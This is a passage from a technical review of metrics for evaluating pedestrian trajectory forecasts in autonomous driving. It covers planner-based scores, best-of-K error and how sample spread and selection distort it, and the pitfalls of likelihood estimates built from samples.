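Counting differences between plans favours the 5% forecast, because the pedestrian usually stays and slowing down usually turns out to have been unnecessary. Scoring the penalty corrects this. The expected penalty is a proper score, since no forecast can lead the planner to a better choice than the true probabilities do. It isn't strictly proper, because the 40% and 80% forecasts lead to the same action.

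PKL also gives a false alarm and a missed crossing similar scores, although a missed crossing may kill someone. Suppose the planner assigns braking a probability of 5% when the pedestrian is on the pavement and 90% when the pedestrian is in the lane. A false alarm then has a PKL of 1.99, and a missed crossing has a PKL of 2.38.

### Rewarding variety in dangerous scenes

Da, Isele and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What Matters* that what a vehicle needs from a forecast depends on the scene. It needs accuracy on a quiet motorway, but at a busy junction it needs to know everything other road users might do so that it can be careful. Their score, ED-Eva, combines a measure of error with a measure of diversity and shifts the balance between them to suit the scene.

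The error measure is ADE, and the diversity measure is GMM-Area Diversity (GAD). To compute GAD, they fit a Gaussian mixture to a road user's forecast positions at each time step, reduce the mixture to one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and take the square root of the determinant of $\Sigma$, which is proportional to the area the forecast spreads over. GAD is the average of this value over all time steps and road users.

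A neural network then estimates the probability $P_c$ that the scene is critical. Its input is 15 time steps of positions, speeds and accelerations for the car and its nearest neighbours, with links between those less than 5 metres apart. Da and colleagues trained it on simulated traffic, using collision checks as labels, and report a precision of 89%. The final score, where higher is better, is

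$$\text{Score} = P_c\cdot\text{GAD} - (1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE}.$$

Suppose a compact forecast has a GAD of 0.1 and an ADE of 0.5 metres, while a varied one has a GAD of 1.0 and an ADE of 0.9 metres. The compact forecast scores higher when $P_c$ is 0.1, at −0.44 against −0.71. Raising $P_c$ to 0.9 reverses the ranking, with the varied forecast at 0.81 and the compact one at 0.04.

But GAD does not depend on what the road user did, so it rewards spread in any direction and without limit. If a model scatters its samples around the pedestrian's actual position with a standard deviation of 2 metres, GAD is 4 and the average error is about 2.5 metres. With $P_c$ at 0.5, that forecast scores 0.75, while one with every sample exactly right scores 0. Da and colleagues suggest limiting GAD by how far a road user could physically travel, which would cap the reward for spread but not remove it.

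They tested the score in closed-loop simulation on 9,059 scenes from nuScenes, with one planner and three forecasting models. In each scene they rated the driving on collisions, jerkiness and travel time. The table gives the correlation between each score and the overall rating. All the scores have the same orientation as the rating, so a useful score should correlate positively with it.

| Score | MTR | AutoBot | Wayformer |
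|---|---|---|---|
| ADE (sign reversed) | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.40 |
| minFDE (sign reversed) | −0.34 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| GAD alone | −0.59 | 0.61 | −0.59 |
| ED-Eva | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

ED-Eva is the only score that correlates positively with driving quality for all three models. Without the scene classifier, the correlation turned negative for two of them. Even the positive correlations account for only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving quality. Higher scores also went with fewer collisions, but that correlation was weaker, between −0.11 and −0.16.

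The test also cannot show which model a manufacturer should choose, because each correlation compares different scenes for the same forecasting model. It shows only whether the car drove better in scenes where that model scored well. ADE correlates more strongly with driving quality than ED-Eva does, but in the opposite direction. Taken literally, this would mean choosing the least accurate forecasts. More likely, scenes differ in ways that affect both numbers. In a slow queue, for example, road users are easy to forecast but the car makes little progress. Da and colleagues report no separate results for pedestrians.

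### Counting large errors

Large errors are more likely than small ones to change what a car does, and researchers can count them without a planner. Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026), in *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, counted how many forecasts had an ADE or FDE above 1 metre. They used drone recordings of one junction in Aachen, Germany, and forecast a single 2.4-second path.

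They also changed the training loss to multiply the squared error by 1.2 whenever a coordinate is more than 1 metre off. The final model also receives whether the pedestrian is in one of four crossing areas and the time to collision with up to nine vehicles, which is the number of seconds until each vehicle would hit the pedestrian if neither changed speed or direction.

| Model | ADE | ADE above 1 m | FDE above 1 m |
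|---|---|---|---|
| Positions only, ordinary loss | 0.210 m | 247 | 7,521 |
| Positions only, weighted loss | 0.190 m | 161 | 6,033 |
| With time to collision and crossing areas, weighted loss | 0.184 m | 107 | 5,655 |

The counts are out of 59,095 test forecasts. From the first model to the last, the average ADE fell by 12%, but the number of forecasts with an ADE above 1 metre fell by 57%, so the average alone would not have shown most of that improvement. However, the forecasts overlap because a new one starts every 0.2 seconds, so one pedestrian who did something unexpected could account for many of the 107.

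The count still doesn't account for the direction of an error. At the kerb, it includes an error of 1.1 metres along the pavement but not one of 0.9 metres into the lane. The model uses time to collision to make the forecast, but the scoring doesn't. Avineri and colleagues say that the 1-metre limit is a practical choice, not a proven boundary between safe and unsafe, and they do not claim to have reduced the risk of a crash.

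### Objections to relying on a planner

Anyone with the same recordings can repeat such a count, whereas PKL depends on a particular planner. Ivanovic and Pavone object that the planner may be the cause of a worse PKL, and that a planner built for one kind of input favours models that produce that kind. Their learned cost function is meant to avoid this, because different planners can minimise the same cost. It still depends on which terms they include and whose driving they learn it from. In the nuScenes version, the weight on being close to someone now was about 49 times the weight on being forecast to come close. A cost function with other terms might have given forecasts more weight.

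McAllister and colleagues, by contrast, see using the car's own planner as an advantage, because that planner will have to act on the forecasts. This is a good argument for a company choosing a model for its own vehicle, but a poor one for a public benchmark, because groups with different planners would get different scores for the same forecasts. CAPO would have a further problem as a metric, because its weights come from the model's own samples and two models would therefore weight the same pedestrian differently.

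Philion and colleagues' solution is a shared planner on a public server where everyone can submit results. This makes the scores comparable, but the planner's faults affect all of them. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020), which examined PKL on nuScenes, points out that the planner receives no route, so at a junction it may be unable to determine whether the car will turn left or right.

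A cautious planner can also hide a bad forecast. If the car slows down for anyone within 2 metres of the road, it makes the same plan whether the forecast puts the pedestrian on the kerb or in the lane, so PKL is zero either way. A stationary car has a similar effect. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* reports a PKL of 0.77 for one detector over all scenes but only 0.13 when the car was standing still, although the detector's ordinary accuracy was slightly lower then.

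Supporters can reply that the score should behave this way, since an error that changes nothing does no harm. That holds only for the present planner, and the same forecasts may start to cause collisions if the manufacturer later makes it less hesitant. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) gives a more useful reply by comparing the costs that the planner assigns to its options as well as the plan it chooses. In one example, false detections near the car hardly changed the car's behaviour or the PKL but greatly changed those costs.

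In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) object that PKL and CAPO rely on fixed recordings, in which other road users don't react when the car departs from its recorded behavior.

Most researchers who proposed these metrics do not want to abandon the ordinary scores. Philion and colleagues say they are not proposing PKL as the only way to judge a detector. In Ivanovic and Pavone's formula, every weight is at least 1, so an error counts even when it has no effect on the plan.

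## How the error depends on the number and choice of samples

Most rankings still use best-of-20 error. This error falls when a model forecasts better, but it can also fall when a model merely spreads its samples more widely or when a researcher picks the 20 samples more carefully. Readers cannot tell from a single published score which of these lowered the error.

### What random scatter can earn

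Suppose a forecaster knows only that a pedestrian will end up within a distance $R$ of some point, and scatters K samples at random over that disc. If the pedestrian ends up at the centre, one sample misses by more than $r$ with probability $1-r^2/R^2$, which is the share of the disc's area that lies beyond $r$. All K samples miss by more than $r$ with that probability raised to the power K. Adding this up over all distances gives the expected distance to the nearest sample:

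$$\int_0^R \Big(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\Big)^{K} dr \;=\; R\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{2i}{2i+1}.$$

| Samples (K) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected error | 0.67R | 0.37R | 0.27R | 0.19R |
| With R = 2 m | 1.33 m | 0.74 m | 0.54 m | 0.39 m |

A forecast that scatters 20 samples evenly at random over a disc with a 2-metre radius gets a minFDE20 of about 0.39 metres, the same as AgentFormer's average in Weng and colleagues' comparison. The error is about the same if the pedestrian ends up anywhere within a metre of the centre, because the nearest sample is almost always less than a metre away and so the edge of the disc hardly matters. A forecaster could therefore take a single guess that is wrong by a metre, scatter 20 samples around it in this way and report an error of about 0.39 metres, without having learned anything more about the pedestrian.

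Single guesses on ETH/UCY have errors of about that size. The central path of Sukup and colleagues' STGAT model missed the final position by 1.18 metres on average. Scattering the samples would reduce the error less for real forecasts than in the example, because some pedestrians end up well outside any 2-metre disc. Adding samples also has diminishing returns, because for large K the error is close to 0.89R/√K, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

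*MGF* reports how far apart each model's samples are on ETH/UCY, measured as the average distance between the final positions of two samples for the same pedestrian. FlowChain, in the table, is an earlier model of the same type as MGF.

| Model | Distance between final positions | minADE20 / minFDE20 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 2.62 m | 0.23 / 0.39 m |
| MGF | 2.48 m | 0.21 / 0.34 m |
| Trajectron++ | 1.37 m | 0.31 / 0.52 m |
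| Social GAN | 1.31 m | 0.61 / 1.21 m |
| FlowChain | 1.03 m | 0.29 / 0.52 m |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.69 m | 0.44 / 0.75 m |

The two models with the widest spread have the lowest errors, but spread alone does not explain the ranking. Social GAN spreads its samples almost as widely as Trajectron++ and has about twice the error. Random samples as far apart as AgentFormer's would fill a disc with a radius of about 3 metres. Their expected error would be about 0.6 metres even if every pedestrian ended up at the centre. AgentFormer's error is 0.39 metres, so its samples must predict where people go better than random scatter would.

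### Dividing 20 samples between staying and crossing

Spread can also mean giving too many samples to an unlikely outcome. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb has a 90% chance of staying and a 10% chance of crossing. In the earlier examples each outcome was a single point, so one sample was enough to cover it exactly. Here a model is less precise and scatters its samples over a disc with a radius of 1 metre around each outcome, with the two discs far apart. If $n$ samples stay and the other $20-n$ cross, the expected best-of-20 error is

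$$0.9\,c_n + 0.1\,c_{20-n}, \qquad c_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{2i}{2i+1}.$$

The table compares this error with the expected log loss, which is the negative log-likelihood of staying or crossing when the model gives each outcome a probability equal to its share of the samples.

| Samples that stay / cross | Best-of-20 error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19 / 1 | 0.2461 m | 0.346 |
| 18 / 2 (the true 90/10) | 0.2375 m | 0.325 |
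| 17 / 3 | 0.2350 m | 0.336 |
| 16 / 4 | 0.2355 m | 0.362 |
| 15 / 5 | 0.2379 m | 0.398 |
| 10 / 10 | 0.2703 m | 0.693 |

The model with the best score puts the chance of crossing at 15%, when the true chance is 10%. A model that puts it at 25% scores less than half a millimetre worse than the correct model, a difference too small to appear in published results. The log loss clearly separates these two models, at 0.398 for the 25% forecast and 0.325 for the correct one. A planner that slows down whenever the chance of crossing is above 15% would also treat them differently, because it would brake with the 25% forecast and drive on with the correct one.

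The distortion is much smaller here than in the earlier calculation with exact outcomes, where the best-scoring forecast put a 5% chance of crossing at 46%. When an outcome covers an area, each extra sample in the likely area still brings the nearest sample a little closer to the actual outcome, so the best split of samples is closer to the true probabilities. The degree to which best-of-K scoring rewards overstatement therefore depends on how widely each kind of future varies.

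A standing pedestrian is an extreme case, because standing still hardly varies. A calculation shows why AgentFormer's samples can show standing pedestrians setting off too often without worsening its score. Suppose that 5.5% of them set off, as in ETH/UCY, and that one standing sample is exactly right for everyone who stays. Suppose also that those who set off end up at the centre of a 3-metre disc over which the model scatters its walking samples.

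| Standing / walking samples | Best-of-20 error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19 / 1 (close to the truth) | 0.11 m | 0.21 |
| 1 / 19 | 0.03 m | 2.83 |

A model that predicts the pedestrian setting off in 19 of its 20 samples has less than a third the error of a model with nearly the right proportions. A vehicle that used the first model's sample frequencies as probabilities would have to slow down for almost everyone standing at the kerb.

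Weng and colleagues also plot a scene with two pedestrians in which AgentFormer has an error of 0.13 metres under the usual scoring and their jointly trained version has 0.24. Joint scoring reverses the order, giving AgentFormer 0.94 metres and the jointly trained version 0.47. This is a single scene chosen to illustrate the point, but its errors are consistent with the calculation.

### Which distribution minimises the loss

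Gupta and colleagues' variety loss makes best-of-K error part of a model's training objective, so any distortion that lowers this error may also appear in the model's forecasts. In *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction*, Thiede and Brahma (2019) derived the distribution that minimises this loss when the number of samples, N, is large. It is roughly the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to 1.

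Their proof starts with positions along a line, which they divide into small bins:

1. Let $p_b$ be the true probability of bin $b$ and $q_b$ the model's probability. About $Nq_b$ of the samples land in the bin.
2. If the actual position is in that bin, the distance to the nearest sample is proportional to $1/(Nq_b)$, because twice as many samples leave gaps half as wide.
3. The expected loss is therefore proportional to $\sum_b p_b/(Nq_b)$. Under the condition that the $q_b$ add up to 1, it is lowest when $q_b$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_b}$.

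This is because an extra sample helps much less in a bin that already has many samples than in one with few. For two equally wide outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the rule turns odds of 9 to 1 into odds of 3 to 1, which gives a forecast of 75% and 25%, or the 15/5 split in the table above.

Thiede and Brahma add that the result holds in any number of dimensions as long as the distance to the nearest sample falls as 1/N. But that condition fails as soon as people can move in two directions. In the disc, going from 5 samples to 20 cut the error only from 0.37R to 0.19R, about a half instead of three quarters. In $d$ dimensions the distance falls as $N^{-1/d}$, because the samples have to fill a volume. Step 3 then becomes

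$$\min_q \sum_b p_b\,(Nq_b)^{-1/d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q_b \propto p_b^{\,d/(d+1)} .$$

| Dimensions | Exponent | What 90/10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 75/25 |
| 2 (one position on the ground) | 0.67 | 81/19 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 88/12 |
| 24 (12 positions) | 0.96 | 89/11 |

With the exponent for two dimensions, the formula assigns about 16 of the 20 samples to staying. The best split in the kerb example assigned 17, which is close given that the formula assumes a very large number of samples.

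Quantization theory, which studies how best to represent a distribution with a limited number of points, leads to a similar formula. *Winner-takes-all learners are geometry-aware conditional density estimators* (Letzelter, Perera and colleagues, 2024) applies it to networks that output $K$ fixed guesses, of which only the closest is trained. The paper uses Zador's theorem, by which the lowest possible average squared distance to the nearest guess falls as $K^{-2/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. Putting that rate into step 3 gives an exponent of $d/(d+2)$, which is one half for a single position on the ground. The square-root rule is therefore right for squared distance in two dimensions, but not for the plain distance in ADE and FDE.

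The distortion would be almost negligible if all 24 coordinates of a path varied freely, but they do not. A speed and a direction are enough to describe the path of someone who walks steadily, so the relevant number of dimensions for many pedestrians is probably nearer to 2 than to 24.

Thiede and Brahma's own experiments only partly fit this analysis. They raised the density of a one-dimensional bell curve to various powers and found that 0.5 gave the lowest best-of-256 error, as both versions of the theory predict. With a ten-dimensional bell curve, the best power was again about 0.5, even with few samples, whereas the formula gives 0.91. Having few samples should not explain the gap, because according to another of their results, the best power falls as the number of samples grows, so with few samples it should be above 0.91. They call the ten-dimensional result surprising and do not explain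 it. Until someone repeats the experiment, the square root is well supported in one dimension but doubtful as a rule for whole paths.

### What trained models do

A network may also fail to reach the distribution that minimises its loss. Thiede and Brahma tested this by squaring the learned density and rescaling it, which should bring the forecast closer to the truth if the model has learned the square root of the true density. In a one-dimensional test with a known distribution, squaring reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, from 0.128 to 0.019.

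For vehicles on a Californian motorway, the power that made the recorded positions most likely over three time steps was 2.00, as the square-root rule predicts. Motorway traffic may be close to the one-dimensional case, because cars differ mainly in how fast they move along the lane. However, the training gave sideways errors 20 times the weight of errors along the road, which counts against that explanation.

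The result was much weaker for pedestrians. Thiede and Brahma applied the correction to Social GAN on ZARA1, estimating a density for each time step from the model's samples. A higher log-likelihood is better.

| Forecast step | Best power | Log-likelihood before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | −5.57 | −5.24 |
| 2 | 1.63 | −5.87 | −5.77 |

The correction failed from the third step on. The best power fell below 1, so the forecast needed widening instead of sharpening. The correction also failed on more difficult pedestrian recordings. Thiede and Brahma suggest that too many people ended up where Social GAN had given a low probability. On the standard timing, the two successful steps cover only the first 0.8 seconds, so the forecast was too narrow at the distances where a car needs it. Social GAN also trains on a second, adversarial loss, which in theory favours the true distribution.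 The experiment therefore doesn't show that models trained on best-of-K are always too spread out.

Letzelter and colleagues describe a way to keep the varied guesses without losing the probabilities. The network learns a score for each guess that estimates how often the actual outcome is closer to that guess than to any other. A pedestrian forecaster could then output 20 paths, five of them crossing the road, and still assign crossing a total probability of 10%.

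### Choosing better samples from the same forecast

Researchers can also lower the error after training by changing which 20 paths they submit. Mangalam, An and colleagues (2020), in *From Goals, Waypoints & Paths To Long Term Human Trajectory Forecasting*, introduced a model called Y-Net, which first produces a map of probabilities for the pedestrian's final position. Their "test-time sampling trick" then works as follows:

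1. Draw 10,000 final positions from the map.
2. Discard those in places with less than 1% of the map's highest probability.
3. Group the rest into 19 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points together.
4. Use the 19 cluster centres and one estimate of the most likely position as the 20 destinations.

Mangalam and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts 30 seconds ahead. On drone recordings from Stanford University, the trick reduced minFDE20 from 86.98 to 66.71 pixels and minADE20 from 52.31 to 47.94. On drone recordings of German junctions, minFDE20 fell from 28.52 to 21.13 pixels. These are reductions in final error of 23% and 26%. (They give them as 30.4% and 35.0%, which are the differences as a share of the lower figure.)

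Spacing the samples evenly could by itself account for an improvement of that size. If 20 samples are placed at random in a disc of radius R, the nearest one is about 0.20R from a typical point inside it. Spreading them evenly reduces this distance by a quarter, to about 0.15R, but gives no more information about where in the disc the pedestrian will be.

*SocialVAE* (Xu, Hayet and Karamouzas, 2022) uses a similar method called Final Position Clustering. The model draws more paths than it needs, groups them by final position, and keeps the path nearest the middle of each cluster, so every submitted path is one the model produced. The method is meant to avoid wasting a small number of samples on near-duplicates or very unlikely paths. *MGF* clusters whole paths instead of final positions. For a basic version of that model, clustering lowered the average ETH/UCY errors from 0.33 and 0.61 metres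 to 0.29 and 0.54.

PECNet, the model introduced in *It Is Not the Journey but the Destination* (2020), instead adjusts the random numbers that it turns into destinations. Its "truncation trick" changes how widely those numbers vary, trading diversity against accuracy without retraining. Mangalam and colleagues object that researchers have to find a suitable width by experiment for each value of K. A setting that suits 20 samples may therefore be wrong for a planner that uses five.

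*Non-Probability Sampling Network for Stochastic Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bae, Park and Jeon, 2022) provides the clearest evidence of how much sampling matters, because it tests the same changes on several existing models. The first change replaces the models' ordinary random numbers with a quasi-random sequence, which fills the range of possible inputs more evenly. The second uses a small network, NPSN, to choose the 20 inputs based on the pedestrians' past paths. The table gives average minADE20 and minFDE20 on ETH/UCY in metres.

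| Model | Random | Quasi-random | Learned sampler (NPSN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.305 / 0.518 | 0.297 / 0.502 | 0.258 / 0.425 |
| PECNet | 0.321 / 0.560 | 0.312 / 0.535 | 0.279 / 0.439 |
| SGCN | 0.352 / 0.626 | 0.291 / 0.496 | 0.213 / 0.360 |
| STGAT | 0.444 / 0.867 | 0.436 / 0.852 | 0.419 / 0.804 |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.447 / 0.753 | 0.384 / 0.639 | 0.280 / 0.449 |
| Social GAN | 0.530 / 1.037 | 0.526 / 1.029 | 0.501 / 0.958 |

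SGCN ranks third with random samples but first when all the models use quasi-random samples, although the models' forecast distributions are unchanged. SGCN and Social-STGCNN improve most because each needs only two random numbers per sample, and 20 points can cover two dimensions fairly evenly. The other models need between 8 and 25 random numbers per sample, and 20 points leave most of a space with that many dimensions empty, regardless of their placement.

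The learned sampler, NPSN, improves the scores further, though the reason is less clear. Bae and colleagues write that NPSN controls only the random inputs, but they also describe training the forecasting models with it, so some of the gain may come from extra training. The sampler's loss combines the best-of-20 distance itself with a term that pushes the 20 inputs apart.

They also tested each part of the loss separately on SGCN. Without the best-of-20 part, the sampler was trained only to keep its inputs apart, yet ADE still fell from 0.35 to 0.25 metres and FDE from 0.63 to 0.44. With both parts, ADE was 0.21 and FDE 0.36. About 70% of the improvement therefore came without any reward for getting close to the recorded path, and it could not have come from a better model of pedestrian movement in SGCN, because the spacing part depends only on the inputs.

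*Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization* (Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues, 2024) explicitly optimises minADE. It combines the weighted paths of three existing models for vehicles and treats them as the true distribution. An algorithm then adjusts a small set of paths to minimise its expected minADE under that distribution. Taking the most probable paths instead did worse, and its results deteriorated as the models proposed more paths, because the most probable ones tend to resemble each other.

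The choice of path affects the error even when a model submits only one. In Biktairov and colleagues' experiments with vehicles, the same model had an ADE of 1.450 metres when they scored its most likely path and 1.287 metres when they scored an average of its likely paths.

Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable unless both state how they chose their samples. On ETH/UCY, Y-Net reported a minFDE20 of 0.27 metres against 0.41 for Trajectron++, but their minADE20 scores were almost the same, at 0.18 and 0.19. A sampling method that spaces out final positions should improve FDE most, so part of Y-Net's lead may come from its sampling. Also publishing the score for plain random samples would show how much. Random samples give a slightly different score each time, so Bae and colleagues averaged 100 repetitions.

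### Should rare futures get extra samples?

Many researchers see the extra coverage as a benefit. *MGF* argues that pedestrians in the training data mostly walk straight on, so models neglect turns and other less common patterns. Bae and colleagues likewise want a sampler to include a pedestrian turning off towards a shop, even if that is unlikely. For a car, failing to forecast a crossing is much worse than forecasting one that doesn't happen.

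The argument is convincing when the vehicle can evaluate only a few paths. If a pedestrian has a 5% chance of crossing, 20 random samples will include no crossing 36% of the time. A set of 10,000 samples will include about 500 crossings, and clustering is likely to keep at least one. Distelzweig and colleagues make a similar point about planners, which cannot process a very large set of paths and need a small one that represents the possibilities.

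But a forecast can include a crossing without exaggerating its probability. The earlier planner's 10% threshold for slowing down already allows for the greater harm of a missed crossing. If the forecast also follows the square-root rule, a stated chance of 10% corresponds to a true chance of only 1.2% (3.6% with the two-dimensional exponent), and the vehicle will slow down for many people who are very unlikely to cross.

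Clustering can avoid this problem if each path is weighted by its cluster's share of the original draws, which estimates the cluster's probability. For example, a model could submit one crossing path with a weight of 5% and 19 staying paths that share the other 95%, giving a planner both the coverage and the right probability. Best-of-20 does not use these weights, so researchers have no reason to report them unless they also use a score that does.

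Extra coverage is easiest to justify for a planner that ignores probabilities and avoids every path in the set. However, absurd samples, which best-of-20 does not penalise, also degrade such a planner's decisions the most.

### Error as a curve over K

Finet and colleagues propose plotting the error against the number of samples, K, instead of reporting it only at K = 20. The curve would show whether a model needs many samples to produce a path close to the true one, and researchers could read off the error at the number of paths their planner can handle, perhaps five.

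The table compares two invented models. One always outputs the same path, which ends 0.5 metres from the pedestrian. The other scatters its samples over a 2-metre disc centred on the pedestrian's final position.

| K | Same path every time | Scattered over 2 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 m | 1.33 m |
| 5 | 0.50 m | 0.74 m |
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0.54 m |
| 20 | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |
| 100 | 0.50 m | 0.18 m |

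The scattered model's minFDE falls below the other model's at K = 12. It would therefore look like the better forecaster in a paper that reported only minFDE20 and the worse one in a paper that reported only minFDE5. The DESIRE results crossed over in the same way. Li and colleagues' area under the minADE curve reduces each curve to one number, but it hides where the curves cross.

The meaning of a curve of error against K depends on how researchers choose the samples at each point. They can pick K paths at random from a larger set, which tests one fixed forecast with different numbers of samples. Or they can choose a new set for each K, as Y-Net's clustering does, which tests the forecast and the sampling method together.

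The distinction matters because a forecast with the wrong probabilities can have the lowest error at a single K. In the earlier calculation with staying and crossing as single points, the correct forecast had the best expected score only at K = 2, so no other fixed forecast can match it at every K. A model that changes its samples to suit each K could equal the correct forecast at K = 2 and beat it at every other K.

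## How far a likelihood estimated from samples can be trusted

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) does not depend on picking the closest sample, but it requires a probability density, and many pedestrian models produce only paths. *MGF* lists variational autoencoders, diffusion models, and adversarial networks such as Social GAN as common types that typically cannot compute the probability of a given path. Researchers score these models by estimating the density from samples. Changing the settings of that estimate can change the score by as much as switching to a better model.

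### Building a density from samples

The usual method is the kernel density estimate (KDE) described earlier, which averages small bumps placed on the samples at each time step. In *The Trajectron*, Ivanovic and Pavone drew 2,000 paths for each pedestrian. They left the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, to a standard function from the Python library SciPy, whose default settings choose a bandwidth for each set of samples by Scott's rule. For positions on the ground, the rule gives every bump the covariance matrix

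$$H = S^{-1/3}\,\hat\Sigma ,$$

where $S$ is the number of samples and $\hat\Sigma$ is their covariance. Each bump is therefore a smaller copy of the whole cloud of samples, with 28% of its standard deviation for 2,000 samples and 61% for 20. (Silverman's rule, the other common choice, gives the same width in two dimensions.)

This works well for a single cloud of samples but badly for two separate ones. Suppose a model correctly forecasts that the pedestrian has a 60% chance of staying at the kerb and a 40% chance of ending up 4 metres into the road, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres around each outcome. The samples then have an overall standard deviation of 2 metres in the direction across the road, mostly because of the gap between the two outcomes. With 2,000 samples, the bumps are 0.57 metres wide in that direction, which is wider than the modes. The table gives the resulting NLL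 at two positions, ignoring random variation between draws.

| Density | NLL at the 4-metre mark | NLL at 2 metres, where almost nobody goes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.37 | 8.45 |
| KDE, 2,000 samples | 1.82 | 4.39 |
| KDE, 100 samples | 2.22 | 3.07 |
| KDE, 20 samples | 2.48 | 2.72 |

Even with 2,000 samples, the KDE overestimates the density halfway between the modes by a factor of 58. With 20 samples, it gives the two positions nearly the same density. Although the forecast is the same in every row, replacing the exact density with an estimate from 2,000 samples changes the score at the 4-metre mark by 0.45, slightly more than the average difference of 0.40 between the two versions of Trajectron++.

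The blurring can also change how models rank. If a second model has the same two modes but makes each 10% too narrow, its exact expected NLL is 2.15, compared with 2.12 for the correct forecast. With a KDE from 2,000 samples, the narrow model scores 2.24 and the correct one 2.26, because the blurring widens both forecasts and leaves the narrow one closer to the true distribution. *FlowATC* accordingly describes its KDE-based NLL as approximate rather than exactly proper.

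Narrower bumps blur less but make the score depend on where individual samples happen to fall. With 20 samples and bumps 0.1 metres wide, the NLL is 0.73 if the only nearby sample is 0.1 metres from the pedestrian, and 8.23 if it is 0.4 metres away. Thiede and Brahma choose the bandwidth by building the density from some of the model's samples and keeping the width that best predicts the others. This suits separate modes better than a fixed rule, but it takes more computing.

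### Settings in published work

Papers differ in how they estimate the density. *Motron* (2022), which forecasts whole-body human motion, uses half as many samples as *The Trajectron* and limits how bad any one score can be. The table compares these settings with those of four other models.

| Source | Samples | Density estimate | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Trajectron* | 2,000 | KDE, default bandwidth | None |
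| *Trajectron++* | 2,000 | KDE | None |
| Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | KDE | None |
| *Motron* | 1,000 | KDE | NLL of at most 20 |
| *TrajFlow* | 100 | Another non-parametric method | None |
| *FlowATC* (aircraft) | 20 | KDE, Scott's rule | Bandwidth of at least 50 m |

Copying an NLL from one paper into another's table is therefore risky. Pang and colleagues did this when they compared LB-EBM with the published scores of three other models. Another reason for caution is that *Smooth-Trajectron++ (2023)* retrained the original Trajectron++ on the nuScenes driving recordings and obtained KDE-based scores that differed significantly from the published ones.

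*A Gentle Introduction and Tutorial on Deep Generative Models in Transportation Research* (2024) describes computing the KDE score for several sets of predictions and keeping the lowest. This would bring back the problem with best-of-K error that NLL was meant to avoid, because nobody can identify the best set until the pedestrian's path is known.

### Floors for bad misses and caps for good forecasts

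A forecast that misses badly can have a very large NLL, and a few such cases can determine the average. *Motron* therefore caps each score at 20, which is equivalent to putting a floor of −20 on the log-density. *The Trajectron* and *Trajectron++* describe the metric without mentioning a floor.

A floor on the log-likelihood can determine which model scores better. Suppose two models forecast each pedestrian's position as a round Gaussian, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the other with 0.5 metres. Both Gaussians are centred 0.1 metres from the true position for 90% of pedestrians and 2 metres from it for the rest.

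| | Narrow (σ = 0.1 m) | Wide (σ = 0.5 m) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL for an error of 0.1 m | −2.27 | 0.47 |
| NLL for an error of 2 m | 197.23 | 8.45 |
| Average without a floor | 17.68 | 1.27 |
| Average with NLL limited to 20 | −0.04 | 1.27 |

The narrow forecast loses by a wide margin without a floor but wins with one, even though it gives almost no probability to what one pedestrian in ten does. The floor also gives the narrow forecast the same penalty for a 1-metre miss as for a 2-metre miss, since both exceed the limit.

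A floor is defensible when the density comes from samples, because 2,000 samples cannot show whether a model gives a region a probability of one in a million or one in a billion. Far from every sample, the KDE's value depends almost entirely on the shape of the bumps, so a score of 197 would reveal little about the model. But the floor has to be published, because it caps the score and so changes what an average means. *Trajectron++* lists an NLL of 15.70 for Social GAN on the ETH scene. Without a cap, that average could arise if one position in 20 scored about 276 and the rest about 2. With a cap of 20 and the other positions still scoring about 2, about three-quarters of all positions would have to reach the cap, which would mean the forecasts were badly wrong most of the time rather than occasionally.

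Very good scores need a limit too. If all of a model's samples land on almost the same spot, the bumps shrink with them, and the NLL falls towards minus infinity if the pedestrian is there. *FlowATC* prevents this with its minimum bandwidth. *DiPA* (2022), which forecasts road users' paths, instead caps the density at the peak of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so no position can score below −2.77. Trajectron++'s published average on ZARA2, −2.53, is close to that limit. To average −2.53, a correct round Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres. That precision is more plausible for a forecast 0.4 seconds ahead than for one 4.8 seconds ahead.

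Averaging the score over time steps hides how it changes during the forecast. *The Trajectron* also plots the score for each step. A version of its model restricted to the most likely kind of behaviour scores better than Social GAN at first, but only matches it by the last step. For a car that needs several seconds' warning, the last few steps matter most.

### Metres, centimetres and grid cells

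Switching from metres to centimetres adds 9.21 to the NLL of each position and therefore 110.5 to the NLL of a 12-step path, which can turn a negative score into a positive one. *DiPA* recommends recording the units with every published score. Results in pixels, which are common for drone recordings, cannot be converted without the scale of the image.

A floor on the log-likelihood makes the problem worse, because scores in metres and centimetres then no longer differ by a constant. A limit of 20 on the negative log-likelihood in centimetres is equivalent to a limit of 10.79 in metres, so two groups that both use a limit of 20 but work in different units could rank the same models differently.

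*Discrete Residual Flow for Probabilistic Pedestrian Behavior Prediction* (2019) divides the ground into cells of 0.5 by 0.5 metres and adds up the density in each. The score is then the negative logarithm of a probability, so it doesn't depend on the unit of length and is never negative. In the kerb example, the cell centred on the 4-metre mark has a probability of 5.9%, which gives a score of 2.84. The method was designed to compare models that output a continuous density with models that output a grid. It ignores differences within a cell, and scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same cell size.

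### Scoring one step at a time

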